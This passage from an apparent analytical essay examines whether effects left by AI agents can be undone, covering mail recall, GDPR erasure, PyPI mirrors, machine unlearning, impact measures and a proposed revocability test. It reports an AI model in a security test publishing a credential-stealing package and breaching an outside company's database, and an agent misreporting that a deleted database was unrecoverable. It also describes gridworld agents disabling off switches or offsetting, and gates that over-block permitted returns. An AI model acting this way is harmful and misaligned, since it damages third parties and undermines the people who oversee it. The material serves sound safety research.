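A repair cannot undo an effect once it has reached a person. In the simplest case, where a repair meant that a user's screen should have shown something else, Kim and colleagues' Retro system compensated by emailing the user the difference between the two versions.

Features that claim to recall a message do less than their names suggest:

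- Gmail's "Undo Send" holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. Nothing has left yet, so this is a cancelled sending and not a recall.
- Outlook's recall works only if the sender and the recipient belong to the same organisation and use Microsoft's mail service. A newer version can remove a message even after the recipient has opened it, if the administrator allows that. It cannot reach a copy forwarded to an outside address.
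- WhatsApp lets a sender delete a message from everybody's phone for about two days. The recipient sees a notice that a message has been deleted, and may already have read it.

Recall would not help the invoice company, because all 30 customers are outside it. Holding an agent's outgoing mail until a person starts work in the morning would be more useful than holding it for 30 seconds, which suits a person who has just spotted a typing error.

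Messages may also take effect sooner after delivery as more people let agents handle their mail. A customer might leave a bill unopened for three days, long enough for a correction to arrive, but an agent with permission to pay bills might pay the $420 within a minute.

The company can still compensate by sending a correction, but this only works if the recipient reads it and connects it with the original. A vague apology for "a recent error" might leave a customer unsure which amount to pay. A reply in the same thread that gives both amounts and marks which one is wrong is more likely to work.

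### Data copied to another organisation

The lender's copy of the balances is easy to correct, but only the lender can do it. European data protection law has dealt with this problem for years. If the invoice company's customers are individuals in the EU, their balances are personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the company has duties towards them as the data's "controller", the organisation that decides how and why to use it.

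Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased on certain grounds, for example if the controller no longer needs the data or has used it unlawfully. If the controller has made the data public, it must also take "reasonable steps", given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers using the data that the person wants links and copies erased.

Article 19 covers data that a controller passed to particular recipients. After correcting or erasing the data, the controller must tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person the data is about asks, the controller must also tell them who the recipients are.

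The invoice company needs to correct the wrong balances rather than erase them, so it restores the records and informs the lender. Informing the lender is easy because it is the only recipient and the company knows who it is. If 5,000 anonymous visitors had downloaded the feed from a public web page, the company could not write to them. It could post a notice and ask search engines to delete their saved copies.

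This standard is weaker than the revocability test because a company that makes the required effort and gives notice can comply even if a copy survives somewhere. The right to erasure also has exceptions, so a recipient may be entitled to keep data that it needs for a legal claim. But the standard is stricter in that the company must actually make the correction and send the notices, while the test requires only that it be able to.

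A Belgian case shows why notice has to go in both directions. A customer of the telephone company Telenet asked Proximus, which published directories, to leave out their contact details. Proximus did so, but a routine update from Telenet later put the details back. In terms of the graph, Proximus had corrected one node, but an arrow still led into it from an uncorrected one. In October 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Belgian regulator could require Proximus to inform both Telenet, which had supplied the data, and the other directory publishers to which Proximus had passed it.

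Software registries show what happens when no such duty exists. Many organisations run mirrors, complete copies of PyPI that serve local users faster. According to *IntelliRadar* (2024), a new malicious package spreads quickly to the mirrors, but they receive no formal notice when PyPI removes it. The researchers found over 1,000 malicious packages on mirrors, 781 of them on the Tsinghua mirror in China. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) traces part of the problem to mirror-building software that may copy additions but not deletions.

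*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that the major mirrors still carried more than 4,500 malicious packages, in 7,200 versions. The Tsinghua and Tencent mirrors removed theirs once the researchers told them. The maintainers had lacked only the kind of notice that Article 19 requires.

Some copies are kept in case the original is lost. Programmers using the language Go usually download modules through a proxy run by Google, which stores its own copies. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) examined malicious Go modules whose source had disappeared from GitHub and found that the proxy often still served them long afterwards. Someone checking GitHub would have concluded that the modules were gone.

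### Data absorbed into a trained model

Suppose the lender also uses the feed to train a model that predicts which customers will pay late. Every balance in the training data then has an arrow to the model. Training spreads the influence of each balance over many of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the lender can't restore the old value in any single place.

Information that an agent stores outside its model is easier to deal with because somebody can find and erase it, though systems often do this badly too. Ding and colleagues list five properties that a long-lived agent should preserve, one of which is that deleting a record also deletes everything derived from it. They note that nothing in a typical agent prevents a deleted record from surviving in a derived copy. If the lender's agent has saved a note that a customer "tends to owe late fees", deleting the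 balance will not delete the note.

The reliable way to fix a model is to retrain it on corrected data, which is step 4 of the procedure. This might take the lender a few minutes for a small prediction model, but retraining a large language model can cost many millions of dollars. Bourtoule and colleagues' *Machine Unlearning* (2021) proposes splitting the data into shards, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. Removing a record then requires retraining only the model for its shard.

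With 20 shards, removing one record takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. But the agent's mistake affected 200 records. If these are scattered at random, the chance that a particular shard contains none of them is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000, so the lender would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. The method suits one person's erasure request much better than a mistake an agent repeated across many records.

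Other methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted material. This takes much less computation, but the material often remains in the weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), tested methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained an average of 21% of what they were supposed to forget. When the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits, a routine way to make a model smaller, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely cancelled it.

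In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger found a similar weakness. They trained "unlearned" models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning.

A more robust method is closer to retraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues partly scrambled an unlearned model's weights, then trained the scrambled model to imitate the unlearned model's answers. In small-scale tests, the resulting model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge as well as one trained from scratch without the data. The method took 60% to 80% as much computing power as training from scratch.

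All three studies tried to remove whole bodies of knowledge. A few wrong balances are a different problem because they may hardly have affected the model. The lender could train a second model on the corrected feed and compare the two models' predictions. If no customer's prediction changes enough to matter, the lender can reasonably keep using the old model. But once it has trained the second model, it might as well switch. If a model is too expensive to retrain, the comparison can't be done.

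### The package Claude Mythos 5 published

In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected.

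The model published three versions of the package, which contained code to collect credentials from any machine that installed it. The journalist Hakan (2026) gives the package's name as mlflow-ui in *Edition 14* of a newsletter on the incident. PyPI had no package of that name before, so no existing software depended on it.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model published a package that anybody could download for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely check new packages by installing them in isolated environments. One company's scanner exposed its credentials while running the package, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The company had no connection with the test, and the model did not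 know the company existed when it published the package.

The package had few victims mainly because it was obscure, and less because it was removed quickly. A package downloaded as often as LiteLLM, about 780 times a minute, would have had roughly 47,000 downloads in an hour.

PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically. This stopped new downloads from PyPI, but did nothing about the effects that had already spread:

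- The 15 systems had already run the code.
- The stolen credentials were at a collection point that the model had set up, and would work until the security company replaced them.
- The model had already been inside the database, and whatever it read there it had read.
- Any mirror that copied the package during that hour could have kept it.

Removal also did not stop the agent, which was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

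The package fails the first clause of the revocability test for the period when Anthropic did not know about it. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and it discovered the incident during that review, on 24 July 2026. It notified the affected organisations three days later. The incidents known by then involved three organisations, and the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything.

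The review relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

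## Reversibility in research on impact measures

A search like Anthropic's can only find harm that agents have already done. An older line of research aims to reduce the need for such searches by giving agents a reason to avoid changes that are hard to undo. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The main product of this research is the impact measure, a score for how much an agent changes its surroundings.

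### The vase and the omelette

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with two examples. In one, an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both agents would do something irreversible by default, but only the broken vase is a side effect, a change that the task did not require.

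A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, then for scratching the table and for waking the cat, and would never finish the list. A ban on irreversible actions is much shorter, but it rules out the omelette, however much somebody wants one. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the reward for the task. At each step the agent receives

*r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) − β · *d*(*sₜ₊₁*; *s′ₜ₊₁*).

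Here *r* is the task reward for taking action *aₜ* in state *sₜ*, where a state is a complete description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. The baseline *s′* is a state chosen for comparison, *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that deviation.

Suppose that breaking the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 0.5, that walking around the vase loses the agent 2 points for the extra time, and that the omelette earns 50 points. With β = 20, the penalty for either breakage is 10 points, so the agent walks around the vase and still makes the omelette. With β = 3, the penalty is only 1.5 points, and the agent walks into the vase. With β = 200, the penalty is 100 points, and the agent doesn't make the omelette. In this example β has to lie between 4 and 100, and the designer has to find that range.

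### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. This works well if only the agent changes anything, but if other things change too, the agent gains a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference* and illustrate it with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer who will eat it. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent that loses points for the difference can avoid the loss by taking the dish off the belt.

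The *inaction* baseline is the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to touch it. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt that will otherwise drop and break it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so the intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent loses points at every later step. The agent does best by *offsetting*, which here means taking the vase off the belt, collecting its reward and putting the vase back to break.

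*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline is the state that would hold if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and putting the vase back doesn't reduce the penalty. However, the baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, skipping the latest action would not have kept it from breaking. The usual remedy is to simulate the future from both the actual state and the baseline, with the agent doing nothing in either case, and compare the results.

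The invoice company made a similar choice when it repaired its 200 records. Restoring the previous night's copy of the table would have returned it to the starting state and erased four customers' payments. The company's rule was to restore only the amounts that nobody had changed since. This came closer to the inaction baseline, because it left a table much like the one the company would have had without the agent.

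### Measuring the deviation

Krakovna and colleagues begin with reachability, which scores how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*:

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max over π of 𝔼[γᴺ].

*N* is the number of steps the agent takes to reach *y* from *x* if it follows the strategy π, and 𝔼 is the average over chance events. The discount γ is either 1 or slightly less. If γ is 0.99 and the best route takes 50 steps, reachability is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If no route exists, reachability is 0. If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and reachability is the highest probability of ever reaching *y*.

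The most direct measure of deviation is *unreachability*, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

*d* = 1 − *R*(*sₜ*; *s′ₜ*).

An agent that can never get back scores 1, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred.

*Relative reachability* looks at every state instead of only the baseline. It is the average loss in reachability across the whole set of states *S*:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) Σₛ max(*R*(*s′ₜ*; *s*) − *R*(*sₜ*; *s*), 0).

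An agent that breaks a hundred vases loses more possible futures than one that breaks a single vase, so it receives a larger penalty.

*Attainable utility*, which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces the states with a set of other goals that the agent might have had. If *V*ᵣ(*s*) is the most reward of kind *r* that the agent could collect starting from *s*, and 𝓡 is the set of goals, then in Krakovna and colleagues' notation

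*d* = (1/|𝓡|) Σᵣ |*V*ᵣ(*s′ₜ*) − *V*ᵣ(*sₜ*)|.

The vertical bars mean that the agent pays for gaining ability as well as for losing it.

### Ten letters

Krakovna and colleagues work through an example with two vases, each either intact or broken, which gives four states. An agent that breaks one vase can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so relative reachability is 2/4, or 0.5.

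The same arithmetic works for *n* letters that an agent can send but not unsend. Each letter is either sent or unsent, which gives 2ⁿ states, and before the agent sends anything it can reach all of them. After it has sent *k* letters, only the states in which those *k* are sent remain, and there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of these. With γ = 1, the loss is

(2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) / 2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

Attainable utility depends on which goals the designer picks. Suppose there are ten letters and ten goals, each to keep a different letter unsent, and each goal is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if not. If the agent sends *k* letters, the deviation is *k*/10.

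| Letters sent, out of ten | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, one goal per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

Unreachability gives an agent that has sent one letter no reason to hold back the other nine. Relative reachability gives it some reason, but less with each letter. The second letter adds 0.25 to the penalty and the tenth about 0.001, so the penalty for ten letters is only about twice the penalty for one. For the invoice agent's 30 emails, the last would add about one billionth. Setting a separate goal for each letter makes every letter add the same penalty, but the designer has to know in advance that letters are what matters.

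All three measures also give every letter equal weight, so they penalize an email that reveals a customer's debts to a stranger no more than a birthday greeting. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from people's feedback.

### The gridworld tests

Krakovna and colleagues tested each measure with each baseline in gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. Two of them were the sushi restaurant and the vase on the belt. In the third, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. Strictly speaking, the sideways push is also irreversible, because the agent can push the box back but then ends up on the other side of it.

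The researchers trained the agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 repeats. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour, such as putting the box in the corner, as 0. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant, 0.98 with the vase and 0 with the box. Only the box environment therefore tests whether a penalty prevents harm, while the other two mainly test whether a penalty causes harm.

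| Measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | passes | passes | fails |
| Unreachability | Inaction | passes | fails | fails |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | passes | passes | fails |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | passes | fails | passes |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | passes | passes | passes |
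| Attainable utility | Starting state | fails | passes | passes |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | passes | mostly fails | passes |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | passes | passes | passes |

The table gives the results with a discount below 1. Unreachability fails the box test under every baseline. The agent gets the full penalty whichever way it pushes the box, so it takes the shortest route. Unreachability passes the sushi test with the starting-state baseline for a similar reason. The agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and doesn't affect what the agent does.

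The failures in the vase test occur only under the inaction baseline and are cases of offsetting. Relative reachability avoided them when γ was 1 and the measure counted only losses of reachability. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so at γ = 1 it incurs no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset. When γ is below 1, even a reversible move incurs a small penalty, which the agent can avoid by breaking the vase.

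These results show which combinations can go wrong, but they make the ones that pass look better than they are. For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one with the best true performance, which the agent never saw. A designer who could measure true performance would have less need of a penalty. The agent also had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is not practical beyond gridworlds, because it compares every pair of states.

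### The off switch

The attainable utility measure penalizes an agent for becoming more capable because, according to Turner and colleagues, people must remain able to correct it. Suppose that doing nothing would lead to the agent's shutdown. If it hides, it keeps its ability to pursue many goals, so a measure that counts only losses gives it no reason not to hide. If the measure also counts gains, hiding incurs a large penalty, because an agent that survives can achieve far more than one that has been shut down.

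They tested this in a gridworld where the agent could reach its goal only by disabling an off switch within two steps. The agent left the switch alone when it was penalised for both gains and losses in attainable utility. It disabled the switch when only losses were penalised, and also when the penalty was based on relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline. Agents disabled the switch under penalties that counted only losses, but not under those that counted all change. They also point out that penalising every change makes it harder for an agent to improve anything.

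Of the seven agents that Turner and colleagues compared, only full attainable utility did well in all five of their gridworlds. A version with the starting-state baseline stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone, and one with the inaction baseline rescued a vase and then put it back on the belt. A version that learned without a model of the future disabled the off switch because it looked only one step ahead, and by then it had not yet gained much from doing so.

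The other goals in these tests were random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, but five were enough in the gridworld where the agent could push a crate into a corner. The agent did not need a list of what people valued, because breaking or jamming things interferes with so many goals that a few random ones are enough to detect it. However, the tests used maps of only a few dozen squares, and in an office, random goals might seldom involve the customer whose debts an email reveals.

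### Preparing for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, offer a reason for caring about reachability at all. Side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that has broken the vase can't be useful to a person who wants to put flowers in it. So besides the reward for its current task, the agent receives a bonus for how well it could carry out possible future ones:

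bonus(*s*) = β · *D*(*s*) · Σᵢ *F*(*i*) · *R*(*s*; *gᵢ*).

Future task *i* is to reach the state *gᵢ*, and *F*(*i*) is the probability that it comes next. *D* is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as an equally likely goal, so the bonus is proportional to average reachability.

A plain reward for reversibility is the special case in which the only possible future task is to put everything back as it was at the start. That is a narrow guess about what people will want next. A company that changes its mind about an invoice run may want the old balances back, but it may equally want the same run with a different fee.

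The simple bonus encourages interference. For example, if a customer is about to eat the sushi, the agent takes the dish away, because eating it would make every future task that involves the sushi impossible. This can be fixed by counting a future task only as far as it would have been achievable by default. In a deterministic environment, if the agent could reach the goal in *n* steps and a copy that had done nothing could reach it in *n′* steps, the agent gets credit for the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. With this change, the bonus produces the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that an agent with no other task would have no reason to depart from the default. The proof does not cover environments with random events.

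They tested the bonus on puzzles in which an agent collects coins and boxes stand in the way. Coins disappear when collected, so the agent can't return to the starting state after taking the first one. From then on, jamming a box no longer reduced an agent's reward for reversibility. An agent with that reward jammed both boxes in one puzzle and all three in another, as many as an agent without it. The future-task agent jammed neither box in the first puzzle. In the second, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent that used a small neural network to approximate it still caused about one side effect per game.

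The paper also reconsiders the baseline. Suppose an agent must open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline still compares the outcome with a house where the vase is intact, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend the inaction baseline here, although it was the one that produced offsetting in their earlier tests.

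### Objections

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both attempts to undo the agent's own effects. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain that only closing the door is welcome, because the open door was a means to the task while the intact vase was its goal. Existing baselines either encourage both kinds of undoing or prevent both. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a map of causes and effects to protect the effects of completing the task, though they leave open how this would work for tasks without a clear end point.

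They also doubt that doing nothing is a safe default. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a related problem in 2018. On a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so an agent that spills coffee in the car is not penalized, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Another weakness is that an impact measure may not distinguish good, bad and neutral effects. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that makes a small amount of poison over one that makes a larger amount of oxygen. Raising the weight on the penalty would not help, because at some point the plant would shut down. The weight is also hard to set. The usual advice is to begin high and lower it until the agent starts to do useful work,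 but the useful range may be so narrow that one adjustment takes the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) point out that relative reachability and attainable utility both score what the agent itself can achieve. If the agent is penalized for gaining power, it can build a helper that acts independently and leave the power with it, because the measure does not count the helper's abilities. Measures that count only losses do not have this gap, but under them a powerful enough agent could do great damage with little penalty, because it would lose little of its ability to reach other states.

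Naiff and Goel accept that an agent should often clean up a temporary change soon afterwards, as with the front door. Undoing an old change is riskier, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. If an agent gave a customer a discount in January, withdrawing it in June may disrupt a budget the customer has already set. They also note that the agent calculates its impact from its own model of the world, so it isn't penalized for effects it fails to predict. It may even benefit from a model in which its actions look harmless.

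### Impact measures for language-model agents

Nobody can add up reachability over all the states of an office. If each of 200 customer records could hold one of only ten amounts, the customer table alone would have 10²⁰⁰ states. Research on language-model agents has therefore kept some of the ideas from impact measures but replaced the calculation.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility. A main model proposes several actions *a* and scores how useful each one is, *U*(*a*). Smaller models act as reviewers and score each proposal, along with a cautious default *a₀* such as passing the decision to a person. The penalty is the total difference between the reviewers' scores for the action and for the default,

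Δ(*a*) = Σᵢ |*qᵢ*(*a*) − *qᵢ*(*a₀*)|,

and the system takes the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*).

The weight λ, which plays the part of β, adjusts itself after every action:

λ(next) = λ + η · (loss − α).

The loss is 1 if the action turned out to be harmful, 0 if it turned out to be harmless, and in between for lesser harm. The designer chooses α, the target rate of harm, and η, the size of the adjustments. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level on average if one action in ten is harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm approaches α or less, provided the default never does harm and large enough values of λ always lead to the default.

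In a text adventure game with 100 choices per run, an agent without the penalty committed ethical violations at a rate of 21.5%. With α at 10%, the rate was 10.9%, and the average game reward fell from 54 to 49. Results on software tasks were also close to the targets. This approach deals with the problem of choosing the weight, at least when someone can tell soon after each action whether it did harm.

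Controlling the rate of harm works when a company can tolerate occasional harm, but Overman and Bayati say the method is less suitable for rare catastrophes. At a target of 0.1%, an agent that takes 10,000 actions may still do about ten harmful things, and one of them could be deleting the only copy of an archive. The reviewers may also score an action on any grounds, so the calculation no longer includes reversibility. Two actions that alarm the reviewers equally receive the same penalty, even if the company could undo only one.

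Other work uses reversibility without summing over possible futures. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) gives every tool one of four labels, depending on whether it only calculates, reads, makes a change that somebody can correct later, or does something that nobody can undo. Sending an email belongs in the last group because the recipients have read it, even though the mailbox only gains a message. An agent has to get the user's confirmation before using any tool in that group.

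They trained small models to follow such rules. After training, a model with 4 billion parameters completed 99% of familiar tasks, up from 53%, and 83% of tasks in an online shop whose tools it had never seen, up from 74%. But the habit of asking before irreversible actions carried over only partly to the new tools, because the model had learned to associate it with particular tool names. A penalty calculated from consequences, as in the gridworlds, would not depend on tool names.

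Kang and colleagues' gate blocks changes with a low reversibility score. In the simulated shop, it often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may have good reason to request. With GPT-OSS-120B, it blocked returns 150 times and exchanges 103 times, and the model's average score in the shop fell from 0.455 to 0.213. On airline tasks, the gate raised one small model's score by 0.080, but a simpler version that refused nearly every change raised it by 0.087, so the gain may have come from making fewer changes.

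Asking a person instead of refusing also takes that person's time. Waghmare and Sufi, who cite relative reachability as a forerunner of their five classes, replayed 1,209 recorded runs in which nobody had attacked the agent. Their gate would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run.

### Impact measures and the revocability test

None of these papers discusses the revocability test, so the comparison that follows is an inference from their formulas and experiments.

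A pass-or-fail test ignores magnitude, as unreachability does. Suppose the invoice company passes a night's work only if it could undo everything. The night then fails whether the agent misdirects one email or ten. If the task required one irreversible email, the agent would have no reason under this test to hold back the rest, just as the gridworld agent had no reason to keep the box out of the corner. Judging each artifact separately is better because the company can at least count the failures. But an email that reveals one customer's debts and a file that reveals 5,000 customers' debts still count as one failure each.

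The omelette is also a problem for the test. An impact penalty can allow an irreversible change if the task is valuable enough, but breaking eggs fails the test whatever the omelette is for. If a customer asks the company to send a signed contract by midnight, an agent that sends it fails too.

The two approaches also differ in who has to do the restoring. Reachability takes the best strategy available to the agent, while the test depends on what the principal could do with the agent switched off. The results can differ in either direction:

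- Suppose the invoice agent keeps the only copy of the 200 old amounts in its working memory. While it runs, it can restore every record in a few steps, so relative reachability is close to zero. When its session closes the copy disappears, and the records fail the test.
- Suppose the agent deletes a table and has no access to the backups. Relative reachability counts the table as lost, even if an administrator could restore it in ten minutes. The Replit agent, which wrongly told Jason Lemkin that nobody could recover his database, would have scored its own deletion this way.

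Yudkowsky's abortable plans fall in between, because the AI prepares the undo and its operators trigger it.

Helpers also count differently once the agent is switched off. A measure of the agent's own power does not count Naiff and Goel's independent helper, but the test treats it as an artifact like any other, which the principal must be able to find and stop. Impact measures do not require that the principal can find what the agent leaves behind. In a gridworld, the program that calculates the penalty has access to every square. Under relative reachability at γ = 1, an agent that hid a scheduled job in an office and could delete it at any time would incur no penalty for it, because the agent would have lost no options.

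Impact measures have the advantage of influencing an agent's choices before it acts, such as whether to save a draft or send an email, whereas the test applies to whatever the agent has left behind. Their drawback is that somebody has to build the penalty into the agent's training or into the system that picks its actions. A company that rents an agent from a supplier can't build it into the agent's training, but the company can still check whether it is able to find and undo what the agent leaves.

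Turning the test into a reward could lead to interference and offsetting. The test requires only that the principal *can* restore the old state, but a company might go further and score its agent on how closely the customer table in the morning matches the previous night's copy. The agent could then improve its score by rejecting customers' payments, which is interference. If the company scored the agent on having few leftovers, the agent could set up the weekly sales report, get credit for the task, and delete the job before anyone took the inventory, which is offsetting. The company avoids both problems if it only checks what it can undo and lets a person decide whether to undo it.

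The discount on steps could turn the test's yes-or-no result into a score. Suppose the company counts the steps its own staff would need to restore the records, with γ = 0.99. Reachability is 0.95 if one rule repairs everything in 5 steps, 0.61 if a clerk needs 50 steps, and 0.13 if each of the 200 records takes one step. All three count as "can undo" under the test, although the company would much prefer the first. The discount does not determine what score is acceptable.

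The number of steps is only a rough guide to cost. Krakovna and colleagues note that discounted reachability accounts for time but not for a step's other costs. A clerk may need the same four clicks to refund $80 as to refund $80,000. The discount also brings back a problem from the gridworlds. Once an agent is penalized for easily reversible changes, it can gain by reversing work that somebody wanted.

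## Where the test draws the wrong line, and how it could be repaired

The two clauses of the revocability test give four combinations, and an artifact is supervised in only one of them.

| | The principal can undo it | The principal cannot undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The principal can find it | A nightly job in the company's scheduler (supervised) | An email in the sent folder that revealed one customer's debts to another (unsupervised) |
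| The principal cannot find it | An unrecorded key, made under a role whose permissions the company can remove (unsupervised) | A customer list that the agent copied to an outside address, leaving no log entry (unsupervised) |

The unrecorded key fails the test even though the company could switch it off at any time. A principal normally has to find something before undoing it, but removing every permission from a role disables all the keys made under it, including any that nobody knows about. Expiry dates also work on things nobody has found, as does the shared self-destruct instruction in Yudkowsky's abortable plans.

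### Four hard cases

The signed contract that the agent emails to a customer by midnight fails the test, because the company can't take it back without the customer's agreement. But if a manager ordered the email and chose its recipient, content and deadline, it is hard to see what further supervision would involve.

Now suppose the agent leaves a temporary file of invoice numbers in a scratch folder while sorting invoices. The file does nothing, and one command would delete it, but it fails the test because nobody knows it exists. If the company tried to list every such file, its inventory might grow to thousands of entries, which would make the access key harder to spot.

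A job can pass the test and still do harm. Suppose an agent schedules a job at 22:30 to cancel the standing orders of all overdue customers at 23:00. A manager reads about the job at 22:40 and could cancel it with one click, but doesn't know that the list of overdue customers includes 12 who paid that afternoon. By the time the office opens at 09:00, those customers have lost their orders.

In the last case, the agent lists the company in an online business directory and includes the owner's private phone number. The company can see the entry, but only the directory's staff can delete it. If they delete entries within an hour of a request, the company is nearly as well off as with its own delete button, but if they ignore requests, it has no control over the entry. Because the test only says "can", it is unclear whether being able to request deletion is enough.

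### Four rival lines

Other criteria would draw the line at the principal's permission, the principal's awareness, the agent's intent, or a fixed expiry date. The table compares them on the hard cases, assuming that the company had allowed the agent to schedule jobs and advertise, that the agent made honest mistakes, and that the job had a 90-day limit. The "reasonable verdict" is a judgement that some readers may disagree with.

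| Case | Reasonable verdict | Revocability | Permission | Awareness | Intent | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract email | acceptable | fails | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Temporary file | acceptable | fails | depends on how broad the permission is | fails | passes | passes if the folder empties itself |
| 23:00 job | unacceptable | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
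| Directory entry | unacceptable unless the staff have promised to delete it on request | unclear | passes | passes | passes | fails |

Permission handles the contract email correctly, and it can cover the temporary file if the principal allows whatever the task needs. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI recommends recording an agreed scope, with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. In one example, the user approves a plan for a London trip with a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to complete the bookings, so a single approval covers several purchases. But a principal who gives permission in advance can't anticipate every mistake. The company had agreed to scheduled jobs in general, not to a job with 12 wrong names on its list. Permission can also stay in force after everyone has forgotten it, as with a key that a company authorised in 2022.

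Awareness gets only the contract email right. It is stricter than the find clause in one way, because the principal has to know about the artifact, not just be able to find it. But it is much looser in another, because it accepts artifacts that the principal knows about but can do nothing about. The email that revealed a customer's debts would become acceptable as soon as somebody read the sent folder.

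A test based on intent would accept artifacts that the agent left openly or by accident and reject those it left to escape control. It would classify the contract email and the temporary file correctly, but not honest mistakes such as the 23:00 job or the deletion of PocketOS's database by an agent trying to fix a credential mismatch. Intent is also hard to establish. METR defines a rogue deployment by human knowledge and permission alone, and assesses motive separately. Intent matters more for what the principal does next, since an agent that hid one job on purpose may have hidden others.

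Requiring a fixed expiry date works for the temporary file, provided something empties the folder on schedule, and rules out the directory entry, which has no end date. It also wrongly rules out the contract email, which lasts as long as the customer keeps it. Its main advantage is that it limits how long artifacts the principal never found can last. OpenAI's timer applies to the assistant's own actions, so a key the assistant created would need a separate end date.

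All five criteria accept the 23:00 job because none of them considers how soon an artifact will do harm.

### Wording in proposals to restrict AI

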